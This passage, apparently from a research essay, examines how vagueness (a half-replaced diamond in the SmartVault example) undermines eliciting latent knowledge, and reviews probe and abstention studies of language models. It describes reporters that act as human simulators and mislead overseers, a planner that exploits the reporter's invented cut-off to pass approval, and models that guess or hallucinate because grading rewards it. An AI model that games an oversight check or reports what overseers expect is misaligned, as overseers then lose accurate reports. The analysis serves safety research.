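Paganini objects that a cooperative speaker wouldn't behave this way. If Annie is definitely a borderline case of "tall", the most informative reply is "It's indeterminate", not a blurred "yes". Another woman, Mary, is a harder case because she isn't definitely tall, definitely not tall or definitely borderline at any level. Paganini argues that the series must contain someone like Mary, because otherwise it would have a sharp boundary. We can't tell the speaker to stay silent in cases like Mary's, since nothing determinately true picks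 those cases out. An omniscient speaker therefore can't follow a complete set of instructions for the series, and Paganini concludes that the experiment counts neither for nor against supervaluationism.

This would also rule out a perfect rule for when a reporter should output "indeterminate". The lack of such a rule seems to matter little in practice, because the reporter can still give the share of new atoms.

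### Whether to keep asking

In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Rosa holds that the goal of inquiring into a question is to know its answer. Rosa infers that nobody should inquire into a question whose true answer they can't possibly know, and that this rules out inquiring into indeterminate questions. Rosa also accepts a narrower rule, which forbids inquiring into questions that one knows have no true answer.

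The broader rule applies equally if epistemicists are right that the boundary exists but nobody can find it. Field thinks the reason to stop differs between the two cases. His example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are that the usual axioms of set theory leave open. A mathematician whose credences in the hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 may want to know which is right and look for evidence, while one who thinks the question is indeterminate will regard talk of evidence as misguided and may find both possibilities worth developing. Dietz doubts that Field's unusual credences can explain this difference unless someone first explains what they measure.

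An overseer can still properly ask about the diamond, because an overseer who can't see the atoms doesn't know that the case is borderline until the reporter says so. After that, the overseer can still sensibly ask other questions, such as who has been replacing the atoms. Rosa also allows that breaking the rules of inquiry can sometimes help an inquirer. For example, searching for the exact moment when the diamond stopped being ours might reveal the thief, even if no such moment exists.

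The overseers may also need to decide what to count as the same diamond. MacFarlane mentions a film in which villagers carry material to the top of a Welsh hill to raise it above 1,000 feet, the height at which official maps would call it a mountain. The mapmakers had to choose that threshold, even though the villagers could measure their hill.

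## How training can make a reporter invent a definite answer

A reporter can learn its own cut-off for "the same diamond" even if nobody chose that cut-off and every training example was labelled correctly. The training scheme that Christiano and colleagues sketch does not test where the cut-off falls, so training can leave it anywhere in the borderline region.

### What the loss leaves out

Their sample code trains the reporter on records from the vault. Each record holds the footage before an action, the action itself and the footage afterwards. One round of training goes like this:

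1. A person studies the record and asks a question about it, which should be one the person thinks has an unambiguous answer.
2. The predictor infers a hidden state of the world that would explain the record.
3. The reporter reads that state and answers the question.
4. The person gives the answer a loss, which is zero if the answer is good and positive if it is bad.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the reporter to reduce the loss, often together with a *regulariser*, an extra penalty for something like complexity or slowness.

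Christiano and colleagues advise against a loss that compares the reporter's answer with the person's own, because people's answers are partly arbitrary and a human simulator can copy the arbitrary part. Suppose a labeller happens to call a stone "the same" until 52% of its atoms are new. A reporter that imitates the labeller matches every label, but the loss penalizes a direct translator for answering "borderline" at 50%.

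They propose a more forgiving rule, which compares the reporter's answer A with some alternative answer A′:

loss(A) = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

If only 10% of the atoms are new, "no" is unambiguously worse than "yes" and gets a loss of 1. At 50%, neither is unambiguously worse, so both get a loss of 0. "Borderline" might be better than both, but only if the procedure happens to generate it as the alternative. Usually this comparison never happens, because the person in step 1 has avoided the question.

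Their suggestions for cleaning up the data would remove still more borderline cases. One is to train an AI critic to point out how a confident human judgement might be wrong, and they accept that people will then often give no judgement at all. Another is to discard or recheck data points that have a surprisingly large influence on the reporter. These precautions are sensible because a few wrong labels could make training favour the human simulator. If the reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. But when a critic or filter removes a borderline case, training doesn't correct the reporter's answer to it.

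### Two reporters with no errors

Suppose the overseers replace atoms in some test diamonds themselves and keep count. They label a diamond "the same" if at most 30% of its atoms are new and "not the same" if at least 70% are, and they leave out the rest. Suppose also that two reporters both read the share of new atoms correctly from the predictor's state, but one switches from "yes" to "no" at 35% and the other at 65%.

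| Share of new atoms | Human label | 35% reporter | 65% reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32% | None | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | None | No | Yes |
| 68% | None | No | No |
| 90% | No | No | No |

Both reporters have zero loss, yet they give opposite answers about every stone from 35% up to 65%. Another million test diamonds wouldn't distinguish them if people still labelled only the clear cases. A reporter that answers "borderline" throughout that range also has zero loss, and so does one that answers at random there.

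Which of these reporters comes out of training depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on one solution among several that fit the data equally well. This bias may work against "borderline". A yes-or-no reporter needs one cut-off, while a reporter with three answers needs two, plus an answer that it never had to give in training. A complexity penalty, one of the regularisers that Christiano and colleagues consider, would then favour the invented boundary. The effect could be small if the reporter starts out as a language model that can already use the word "borderline".

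The method for getting probabilities from such a reporter makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues note that their forgiving loss is weak on forecasts, because if the diamond does stay in the room, it isn't clear that a forecast of 10% was unambiguously worse than one of 90%. They propose instead that the reporter answer about one sampled state of the world at a time, so that overseers can count the answers over many samples. But if the predictor knows that half the atoms are new, then half the atoms are new in every sample. The 65% reporter answers "yes" each time, so the overseers get a probability of 1, while the 35% reporter would have given them 0.

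Suppose instead that the predictor assigns equal probability to 20% and 50% of the atoms being new. The 65% reporter still gives a probability of 1, and the 35% reporter gives 0.5. An overseer who saw the 1 could not tell from it that there was an even chance of a borderline case.

### A planner that stops at the boundary

The SmartVault's AI searches for plans that score well. Suppose it also gains a little from every atom it replaces, perhaps because someone pays for the old carbon, and that overseers approve a plan only if the reporter says the diamond will still be the same one. If *s* is the share of atoms replaced, the AI's problem is to

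maximise *s*, provided that the reporter answers "yes" at *s*.

The gain keeps growing until the reporter's answer changes, so the AI stops one atom short of the reporter's cut-off, whether that is 65% or 35%. The AI doesn't need to understand vagueness or intend to deceive anyone, because the search keeps whichever approved plan scores highest, and that plan is the one just short of the cut-off.

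It would be a mistake to take comfort from how rarely borderline cases turn up in ordinary data. Suppose that only one possible plan in 1,000 leaves the share of new atoms between 30% and 70%, that these plans are spread evenly over that range, and that all other plans fall clearly on one side or the other. The 65% reporter approves seven-eighths of the borderline plans, or 0.0875% of all plans. If the AI looks at 10,000 plans, the chance that it finds no approved borderline plan is

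(1 − 0.000875)^10,000 ≈ 0.00016.

Any approved borderline plan replaces more atoms than every plan that leaves the stone clearly the same, so the vault carries one out whenever one exists. Borderline plans therefore make up more than 99.9% of the plans the vault carries out, although they were only 0.1% of the possible plans. Testing the reporter on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this, because the reporter would get almost all of them right.

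Christiano and colleagues would in practice train a variety of reporters and treat a plan as a problem if any one of them reports tampering. The same precaution helps here. If both reporters have to say "yes", the AI must stop short of 35%. With *n* reporters whose cut-offs fell independently and evenly between 30% and 70%, the lowest cut-off would on average be at

30 + 40 / (*n* + 1) per cent,

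which is about 43% for two reporters and 34% for nine.

This approach is weak because the reporters may not be independent. Reporters with the same training data and similar inductive biases might all end up with a cut-off near 50%, and their agreement would then look like knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that compare several of a model's responses to catch false statements, which can miss consistent, systematic errors. Overseers could try to make the cut-offs differ, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a lone dissenting reporter stops being good evidence of trouble once training has made the reporters differ for the sake of differing.

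### Other pressures towards "yes" or "no"

Developers would probably build a reporter out of an existing language model, which would keep habits from its earlier training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that guessing is one of those habits. Most evaluations give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

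*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that people who compare models' answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

The birthday question in that example had a right answer that the model didn't know. The question about the half-replaced diamond has none, so whoever writes the answer key has to make one up. If they choose "yes" or "no", a reporter that guesses might earn the point, but one that answers "indeterminate" can't.

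Taking points off for wrong answers only partly fixes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or in other words when *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. But that confidence is the probability of matching the answer key. A model that has worked out that the key's author counts anything below 52% as a "yes" can be nearly certain of matching the key on a case at 50%, so it will answer "yes". A model that hasn't worked this out learns to say "I don't know". The grading rewards "indeterminate" only if the key sometimes lists it as the correct answer.

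The forgiving loss doesn't reward guesses about borderline cases, so it avoids the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. But it doesn't penalise these guesses either, so a model that already tended to guess before this training would keep doing so.

Consistency checks also push reporters toward definite answers. Christiano and colleagues consider training separate reporters for different questions, which would keep each reporter simple. At 50%, one reporter might say the stone is the original while another says it is a replacement. A penalty for inconsistent answers would discourage this, but the kind of check they work out in detail assumes that everything is either true or false.

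That check is for catching human simulators. Suppose a plan has an innocent-looking feature that helps to disable the camera. The predictor's model includes this effect, so given the feature it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to the vault fending off the thief. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time. A human simulator answers as a person who doesn't know what the feature does would. Such a person treats tampering and a successful defence as competing explanations when the diamond looks safe, so over many samples the simulator reports each about 25% of the time but both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which is what independence predicts. Training can therefore penalise the human simulator's negative correlation.

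To run the check, the code queries the reporter for the value that best describes each property, chosen from an exhaustive list. There are four properties (the plan has the feature, there is tampering, the diamond is safe, the diamond looks safe), each true or false, which makes 16 combinations. If one of the properties were "this is the diamond we put in", the list would not include "borderline". Consistency checks can catch random answers but not a cut-off that is applied consistently, so this check would push reporters towards inventing a fixed boundary. The code accepts any list of values, so overseers could add "borderline". Three values per property would make 81 combinations, and someone would have to work out which patterns among them were suspicious.

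Reporters also have to infer things that the predictor's state doesn't record explicitly. A predictor might record where everyone in the building was at each moment, but not that the thief left before the guard came back. A good reporter should be able to infer this from the recorded locations. But a reporter trained only on questions with answers may also infer answers that nothing in the predictor's state settles. For example, it may infer from "half the atoms are new" that "it's the same diamond", in the same way as it inferred that the thief had left.

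Christiano and colleagues warn more generally that when a human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the predictor, a reporter can easily make up the structure that its evaluators hope to find. The 65% reporter would be hard to catch because its answer depends on a quantity that the predictor does track, and only the point at which the answer changes is made up. If researchers edited that quantity inside the predictor, the answer would change as it should.

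A reporter might also take its cut-off from a person the predictor models. To forecast what will happen to the vault, a predictor may need to represent what the insurer would say about the stone. The insurer is right in all the clear cases, so a reporter that reports the insurer's opinion has zero loss on them. In a borderline case, it applies the insurer's rule and presents the result as the predictor's belief.

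### How people label borderline cases

People will sometimes fail to keep borderline cases out of the data, so some will get labels. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people judge such cases, mostly with everyday words like "tall".

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, including the epistemicist Timothy Williamson, asked one group of Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another group for the greatest height that makes it false. In one of the studies, the 52 students in the "true" group gave an average of about 180 cm and the 56 in the "false" group gave about 164 cm, leaving a gap between the two averages. "Old" and "long", said of a film, left similar gaps.

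The researchers then asked about precise boundaries that most people don't know, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians. They found a gap there too, between 171 cm and 150 cm. They concluded that people treat "tall" as a word with a sharp but unknown boundary. On this account, people avoid applying words near the boundary because applying a word wrongly seems worse than failing to apply it.

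Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* (2011), object that asking for "the smallest height" presupposes that there is one. They also found an ambiguity in the sentence the students had to complete, which said that a man is tall if his height is at least a certain number of centimetres. Any safely large number, such as 200, makes that sentence true, so cautious students could answer truthfully without saying where they thought tallness began. The researchers repeated the original questions with students in Canada and gave other students a version that asked only for the lowest or highest value.

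| Word and wording | Average lowest value for "true" | Average highest value for "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall", Bonini and colleagues | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm | Gap |
| "Tall", original wording repeated | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | Gap |
| "Tall", revised wording | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm | Overlap |
| "Old", Bonini and colleagues | 76.6 years | 62.3 years | Gap |
| "Old", original wording repeated | 58.6 years | 52.3 years | Gap |
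| "Old", revised wording | 38.7 years | 43.7 years | No significant difference |

The gaps disappeared under the revised wording. Serchuk and colleagues don't take this as support for a rival theory, because they think almost any theory of vagueness could explain almost any result of this kind of experiment. They seem to be right, but the results are still relevant to labels. A change of wording moved the average starting point of "tall" by nearly 16 cm. Some participants left the revised questions blank, and others wrote on the form that the question was absurd. A data set that kept only the numbers would omit those objections.

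Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), let people answer "can't tell". They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″, and asked whether various statements about each man were true or false. Nearly everyone agreed about the shortest and the tallest man. The man in the middle was 5′11″ (about 180 cm), and the students disagreed about him:

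| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |

People were more willing to reject a statement than to accept its opposite. The two rejection rates, 44.7% and 67.1%, add up to more than 100%, so at least nine of the 76 students must have rejected both statements. Alxatib and Pelletier take this as evidence for theories on which neither statement is true of a borderline case.

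An epistemicist could reply that the students were being careful and avoided "can't tell" because it sounds like giving up. Alxatib and Pelletier answer that careful people should also have rejected "He is tall and not tall", which students readily called true. They also report that when Serchuk and colleagues offered an answer that meant "something other than true or false", people used it for a borderline case of "not tall". So the number of people who seem to regard a case as indeterminate depends a good deal on which answers the form offers.

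*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) describes an experiment by William Labov in which people named drawings of containers. They agreed about typical cups and bowls but were inconsistent about objects too wide for a cup and too narrow for a bowl. Other research found that the same person may judge a borderline case differently at different times.

A human simulator's answer depends on what people can see. If the atoms change in secret, people see an untouched stone and the simulator answers "yes". If the footage includes a counter of new atoms, the simulator reproduces the way people judge borderline cases. Suppose people judged a stone with 50% new atoms just as the students judged the man of 5′11″, and training rewarded matching one randomly chosen person's label. The best answer to "It is the same" would be "true", which matches 46.1% of labels, while "can't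 tell" matches only 9.2%. The best answer to "It is not the same" would be "false". The simulator would then firmly and consistently report that the diamond is the same, although fewer than half the people said so.

A simulator that reported proportions would do better, since 46% to 45% at least shows that people are split. But if the overseer asked whether the stone was *not* the same, the split would be 25% to 67%, and the diamond would seem much safer. The real figures for diamonds would surely differ from those for students judging heights, but whatever they are, collecting more labels would only help the simulator copy them more exactly. If a definite label on a borderline case counts as a mistake, Friedl and colleagues' theorem about graders with predictable mistakes applies here too.

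### Whether a direct translator would carry the indeterminacy over

Someone hopeful about elicitation can reply that these are all faults of the reporters. A direct translator applies the human concept to what the predictor knows, so if the concept doesn't settle the case, the translation shouldn't either. Christiano and colleagues describe an ideal translation as combining two correspondences, one between the predictor's model and reality and another between reality and the human's model. For the half-replaced stone, the first correspondence links the predictor's model to a real stone with half its atoms new, but the second gives no answer because the human concept doesn't settle such a case. A faithful translator would report this, and the 35% and 65% reporters would both be mistranslating.

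That seems right as an account of what a translator ought to do. Whether training could produce one depends partly on the predictor, which would need to meet some conditions:

- Its state must distinguish a stone that is known to be half new from a stone whose share of new atoms is unknown. A predictor that tracks every atom does this.
- It must contain information about how people use "the same diamond", including the fact that they hesitate or disagree in the middle. A predictor that forecasts footage of an empty room might never need this, but one that forecasts what people will say about the diamond would.
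- It must hold that information in a form that the reporter can tell apart from a forecast of one particular person's opinion, such as the insurer's.

If epistemicists are right, a predictor that met these conditions would still be uncertain where the boundary lies, and a faithful translator would report that uncertainty.

The reporter also needs a reason to use the information, and overseers could supply one through the labels. People can be confident that a case is borderline, so "Is this a borderline case?" often has an answer they think is unambiguous. Suppose they label stones between 45% and 55% as borderline, and count a plain "yes" or "no" about them as unambiguously worse. The 35% and 65% reporters now both have a positive loss. If a reporter has zero loss and its answers go in order from "yes" to "borderline" to "no", the first change must come between 30% and 45%, and the second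 between 55% and 70%. An AI that needs a "yes" can then replace at most about 45% of the atoms, whereas before it might have replaced almost 70%. Both boundaries are still partly invented, but each can move only within a range of 15 percentage points, compared with 40 for the single boundary.

These labels wouldn't separate the translator from the human simulator. Both would learn to answer "borderline" at 50% when a counter of new atoms is in view. If the replacement were hidden, the translator would still answer "borderline", but the simulator would go back to "yes". The labels also can't give the predictor a distinction it lacks, and only tests on actual models can show whether models represent "borderline" differently from "unknown".

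## What language models represent and say when a statement has no truth value

Researchers use *probes* to find out which distinctions a model represents. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled statements to predict each statement's label from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information about the label, though the model may not use that information.

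Most truth probes have only two labels. A typical one computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score above zero and false ones below. Every statement then lands on one side or the other. If half the atoms in the vault's diamond are new, the probe will call "This is the diamond we put in" true or false, even if the activations look like neither. Treating scores near zero as a middle answer doesn't help much. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out, a middling score could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling statements apart.

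### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third label, "neither", and three datasets to train and test it on:

| Subject | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Uses of medicines | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
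| Meanings of words | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The names in the "neither" statements are made up and don't appear in the real world or in fiction. About half the statements in each group contain "not", so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation.

The method has several steps:

1. It takes the activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the useful signal need not be at the end of the sentence. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia".
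2. A first classifier finds the tokens that best separate one class from the other two, and a second classifier trains on those tokens.
3. The researchers repeat this for each class, which gives three probes: true against the rest, false against the rest, and neither against the rest.
4. A formula turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. A calibration step converts the probabilities into a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with two labels signals uncertainty.

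They tried this on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they applied the same calibration step to three two-way probes and counted a statement as "neither" unless the resulting set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". Even with this option, the two-way probes often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe did much better, and it held up best when trained on one subject and tested on another. Asking the models directly worked less well because they tended to overuse one answer; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, answered "false" too often.

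Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their probe's directions for truth and falsehood span 1.93 dimensions out of a possible 2, by their measure. The figure would be 1 if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. The researchers also pushed activations along the "true" direction and checked whether the correct next words became more likely than random ones. The standardised effect was 0.439 for their probe, against 0.155 for the simplest two-way probe and 0.411 for a more elaborate one.

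Both numbers concern truth and falsehood, though, so neither measures the third signal. The case for that signal rests on the classification results, in which a probe can identify the "neither" statements from the models' activations, even in a subject it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that the activations contain information that distinguishes these statements, but it doesn't show whether the models use that information or what it is about.

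### What "neither" stands for

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as "neither" when the model's knowledge gives too little support both to the statement and to its negation. In symbols, for thresholds ζ and ξ,

P(statement) < ζ and P(negation) < ξ.

The definition puts ignorance and indeterminacy in the same class. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9 and a coin has landed out of sight. The claim that it landed heads counts as "neither", because the model gives "heads" and "not heads" 0.5 each. The claim that the half-replaced diamond is the same diamond also counts as "neither", whether the model gives "same" and "not the same" 0.5 each, as an epistemicist with evenly spread credence would, or 0 each, as on Field's earlier account.

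The test statements cover an even narrower range of cases. There is no city called Staakess, so a statement about it suffers from reference failure, like "The king of France is bald". The researchers mean the invented names to stand in for things a model never learned about, which makes them examples of ignorance. The statements are not vague under either description. The researchers deliberately used simple statements so that nobody could dispute the labels. They say that someone still needs to check whether invented names are a good model of ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

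Another possible, less interesting explanation of the third signal is that the probe has learned to detect strange names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about this by comparing invented statements with statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is untrue of the real world but familiar from a cartoon. The experiment treats one group as if it were true and counts how many ordinary truths the model then stops accepting. If a model accepted 80 truths before and rejects 50 of those afterwards, its retraction rate is 50/80, or 0.625.

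They ran the experiment in two ways on 21 open models. In one version, they retrained the three-way probe with the new labels. In the other, they put 100 of the statements into a prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. Invented statements were generally more disruptive than fictional ones, and the retraction rate in the prompting version was often above 0.5. They checked that crude differences in spelling and activations couldn't fully explain these results.

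How a model treats a statement that people label "neither" depends partly on how familiar its words are. "This is the diamond we put in" contains only familiar words, so a signal that researchers found with unfamiliar words like "Staakess" and "Marbate" might not appear for it.

A follow-up treats the third label as a state of mind. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of probe to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and read its outputs as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They then measure how well each belief survives alongside the model's other commitments:

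stability of P = share of the statements x that the model does not disbelieve for which P(P given x) stays above the model's threshold for belief.

Suppose a model's confidence is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris. The median stability across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for medicines. Ambiguity doesn't obviously explain the differences, since beliefs about medicines were slightly less stable than beliefs about word meanings, which the researchers regard as more ambiguous.

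The measure predicts behaviour. When the researchers repeatedly challenged, in conversation, beliefs that a model held with the same probability, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

Reading "neither" as suspended belief suits a question that is still open, such as where an unfamiliar city is, better than it suits the half-replaced diamond. On Field's later view, someone who thinks the diamond question is indeterminate rejects both answers and isn't waiting to find out which is right. The stability measure would still count "This is our diamond" among the claims the model hasn't ruled out, and would then test how stable the model's other beliefs would be if the claim were true.

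A model's activations can also distinguish kinds of statements that its answers confuse. When Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had to classify statements, it called 12 out of 15 ordinary false statements contradictions. But on topics left out of the probe's training, a probe on the model's activations ranked the impossible statement above the merely false one in every pair, and the impossible statements lay closer to semantic nonsense than to ordinary falsehoods. This is an exploratory result from one model and a few dozen statements, and it isn't evidence about truth-value gaps, since impossible statements are still false. But it is a reason not to infer that a model's activations lack a distinction just because its answers fail to make it.

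### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares "borderline" with "unknown". A direct test would use one concept, keep the wording as similar as possible, and change only the reason why the statement lacks a plain answer. Using the earlier stipulation that men are clearly tall from 1.80 metres and borderline from 1.70, it might look like this:

| What the model reads first | "Paul is tall" | "Paul is over 1.80 metres tall" |
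|---|---|---|
| Paul is 1.95 metres tall. | True | True |
| Paul is 1.55 metres tall. | False | False |
| Paul is 1.75 metres tall. | Borderline | False |
| Paul is either 1.55 or 1.95 metres tall, and nobody knows which. | Unknown | Unknown |

The right-hand column is a control. Crosscombe and Lawry observe that "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall", unlike "Ethel is short", has no borderline cases. If a probe classifies the precise statement as borderline at 1.75 metres, it has learned to detect middling numbers rather than vagueness. A probe could also detect the words "nobody knows", so the other rows should include them in reference to something irrelevant, as in "Paul is 1.75 metres tall, and nobody knows his weight".

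The researchers would also need several concepts, such as heights for training the probe and heaps, bald men and diamonds with replaced atoms for testing it. They could take the borderline cases from the middle of each range, where people already hesitate or disagree, to avoid arguments about the labels.

The existing three-way probe is a natural starting point. If it labels the 1.75-metre case "neither", the third signal covers more than strange names, but a reporter that relied on that signal would still confuse vagueness with ignorance. The more important test is whether a new probe can separate "borderline" from "unknown" for a concept absent from its training data. Success would show that the model has the distinction a direct translator needs, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the distinction might exist in a form that a simple probe misses.

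To test whether the model uses the distinction, researchers could then steer the activations for the unknown case towards "borderline" and check whether the model's replies stop including requests for Paul's height. A simpler test needs no access to activations. Researchers could give one copy of the model only the information that Paul is borderline tall, give another only the information that nobody knows whether he is tall, and prompt each to estimate his height. The first copy should give a much narrower range.

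Success wouldn't refute epistemicism, which also distinguishes not knowing Paul's height from not knowing where "tall" begins. The practical benefit to the overseers would be the same on either theory, since they would know whether to send someone to measure Paul.

### Answers when the facts are complete

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, come closest to this experiment, although they tested only the models' answers. Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. "The patients improved" doesn't seem true, because two of them didn't, and "The patients didn't improve" doesn't seem true either, because three did. Linguists say both sentences fall into a truth-value gap. The researchers labelled the third answer "neither" rather than "unknown" because the reader has all the relevant facts.

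They wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and made ten items from each. Some items were controls, such as "All the patients improved", which is false here, and cases in which everyone or no one had the property. Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose between "true", "false" and "neither". The models got at least 95% of the everyone-or-no-one cases right and did about as well on "all" and "not all" sentences. The table shows their results on the two gap sentences when the prompt gave no special help.

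| Model | "Neither" for the positive sentence | "Neither" for the negative sentence | "Neither" for both | "False" for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 3% | 2% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 1% | 1% | 58% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 51% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 46% | 18% | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 21% | 15% | 7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 20% | 12% | 8% | 51% |

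On average, the models recognised the gap for both sentences in only about 5% of scenarios. When they erred, they tended to treat "the patients improved" as "all of them did" and "the patients didn't improve" as "none of them did", and correctly judged each of those claims false. People also tend to reject both sentences when they can answer only "true" or "false". Nakshbandi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 out of 25 adults did so. But when a middle option is available, adults often choose it, whereas these models rarely did.

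The same thing could happen in the vault. When half the diamond's atoms are new, neither "The atoms are new" nor "The atoms aren't new" has a truth value. A reporter built on one of these models would often answer "false" to each. An overseer who asked only about the first statement would probably conclude that nobody had touched the diamond. If they also asked about the second, they would at least notice something odd.

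Explaining the rule in the prompt had mixed results. Yi's rate of recognising the gap rose from 1% of scenarios to 56%. Llama got worse, and its rate of answering "false" to both sentences rose from 54% to 99%. So a model may fail to apply relevant information even when it is in the prompt.

This gap differs from vagueness because, in the standard account, it has sharp boundaries. It begins with the first exception and ends when no patient has improved, although in practice people overlook a few exceptions in a large group. It still resembles vagueness as supervaluationists describe it. One theory that Nakshbandi and colleagues mention evaluates the sentence on two readings, "some of the patients improved" and "all of the patients improved", and finds a gap when the readings disagree. Small models that mishandle two readings seem unlikely to do better with forty, though much larger models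 might well handle both cases.

Direct tests of vague sentences are rarer and weaker. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models to rate sentences from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and told them the three numbers need not add up to 1. Their vague item was "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall", and their example of ignorance was "The number of stars in the universe is even". Each model rated each sentence five times.

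| Average rating | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's height | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| Number of stars | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 |

The models clearly rated the two sentences differently, but the contrast shrank when the numbers had to add up to 1, with indeterminacy at 0.305 for John and 0.482 for the stars. These results are weak evidence. There is only one sentence of each kind, so the 20 ratings in each row are repeats rather than separate tests, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge. The prompt also defined indeterminacy as covering what is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain", which merges having no truth value with being unknown. And the stars aren't a pure case of ignorance, because "star" has borderline cases, such as a cloud of gas still collapsing into one. The number of stars may therefore be indeterminate as well as unknown.

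The ratings may be weak evidence, but they don't fit Field's proposal. If we treat the truth and falsity ratings as credences in "yes" and "no", Field's earlier account predicts a sum below 1 for the vague sentence and a sum of 1 for plain ignorance. The sums were about 0.80 for the vague sentence about John and 0.44 for the sentence about the stars, so the sum was further below 1 in the case of ignorance.

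A better-designed study, *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), examines words like "few" and "many". In it, 203 people rated how accurately sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" described pictures of 2 to 100 objects, giving 20,300 ratings of 1,089 images. As the number of objects grew, people rated "many" higher and "few" lower, without an obvious jump.

The researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities that five vision-language models gave to the same sentences. The correlation for "many" was 0.52 in the best model, about zero in another and −0.17 in a third. The resemblance to people disappeared when the prompt asked the models to describe the image and no longer mentioned the amount of objects. Two of the models generally couldn't give a numerical rating when asked. Wong and colleagues suggest that judging a vague sentence and producing one may rely on different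 processes in these models. They also cite a text-only experiment from 2024 with questions like "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?", in which language models matched people better on precise quantifiers than on vague ones. Counting errors can't explain that result, since the question supplies the numbers.

Even a perfect correlation with people's average ratings of "many" would not settle the elicitation question, because predicting those ratings is what a human simulator does. A model might answer 50 out of 100 because it represents the case as borderline, or because it has learned where people set the slider.

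### Questions that a model should decline

The largest body of evidence on outputs concerns *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, and tested 20 models on them. The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

- The answer is unknown, and further detail in the question wouldn't help.
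- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- The context leaves out something essential. For example, someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.
- It isn't clear what the person meant to ask.

There is no group for borderline cases. The half-replaced diamond would probably go in the first group, alongside questions that have answers nobody has discovered. The scoring doesn't separate these two kinds of question either. Another language model marked whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time. It counted "I don't know", a caveat or an explanation of why the question has no answer as abstaining. A reporter could therefore get full marks for saying "I don't know" about the diamond.

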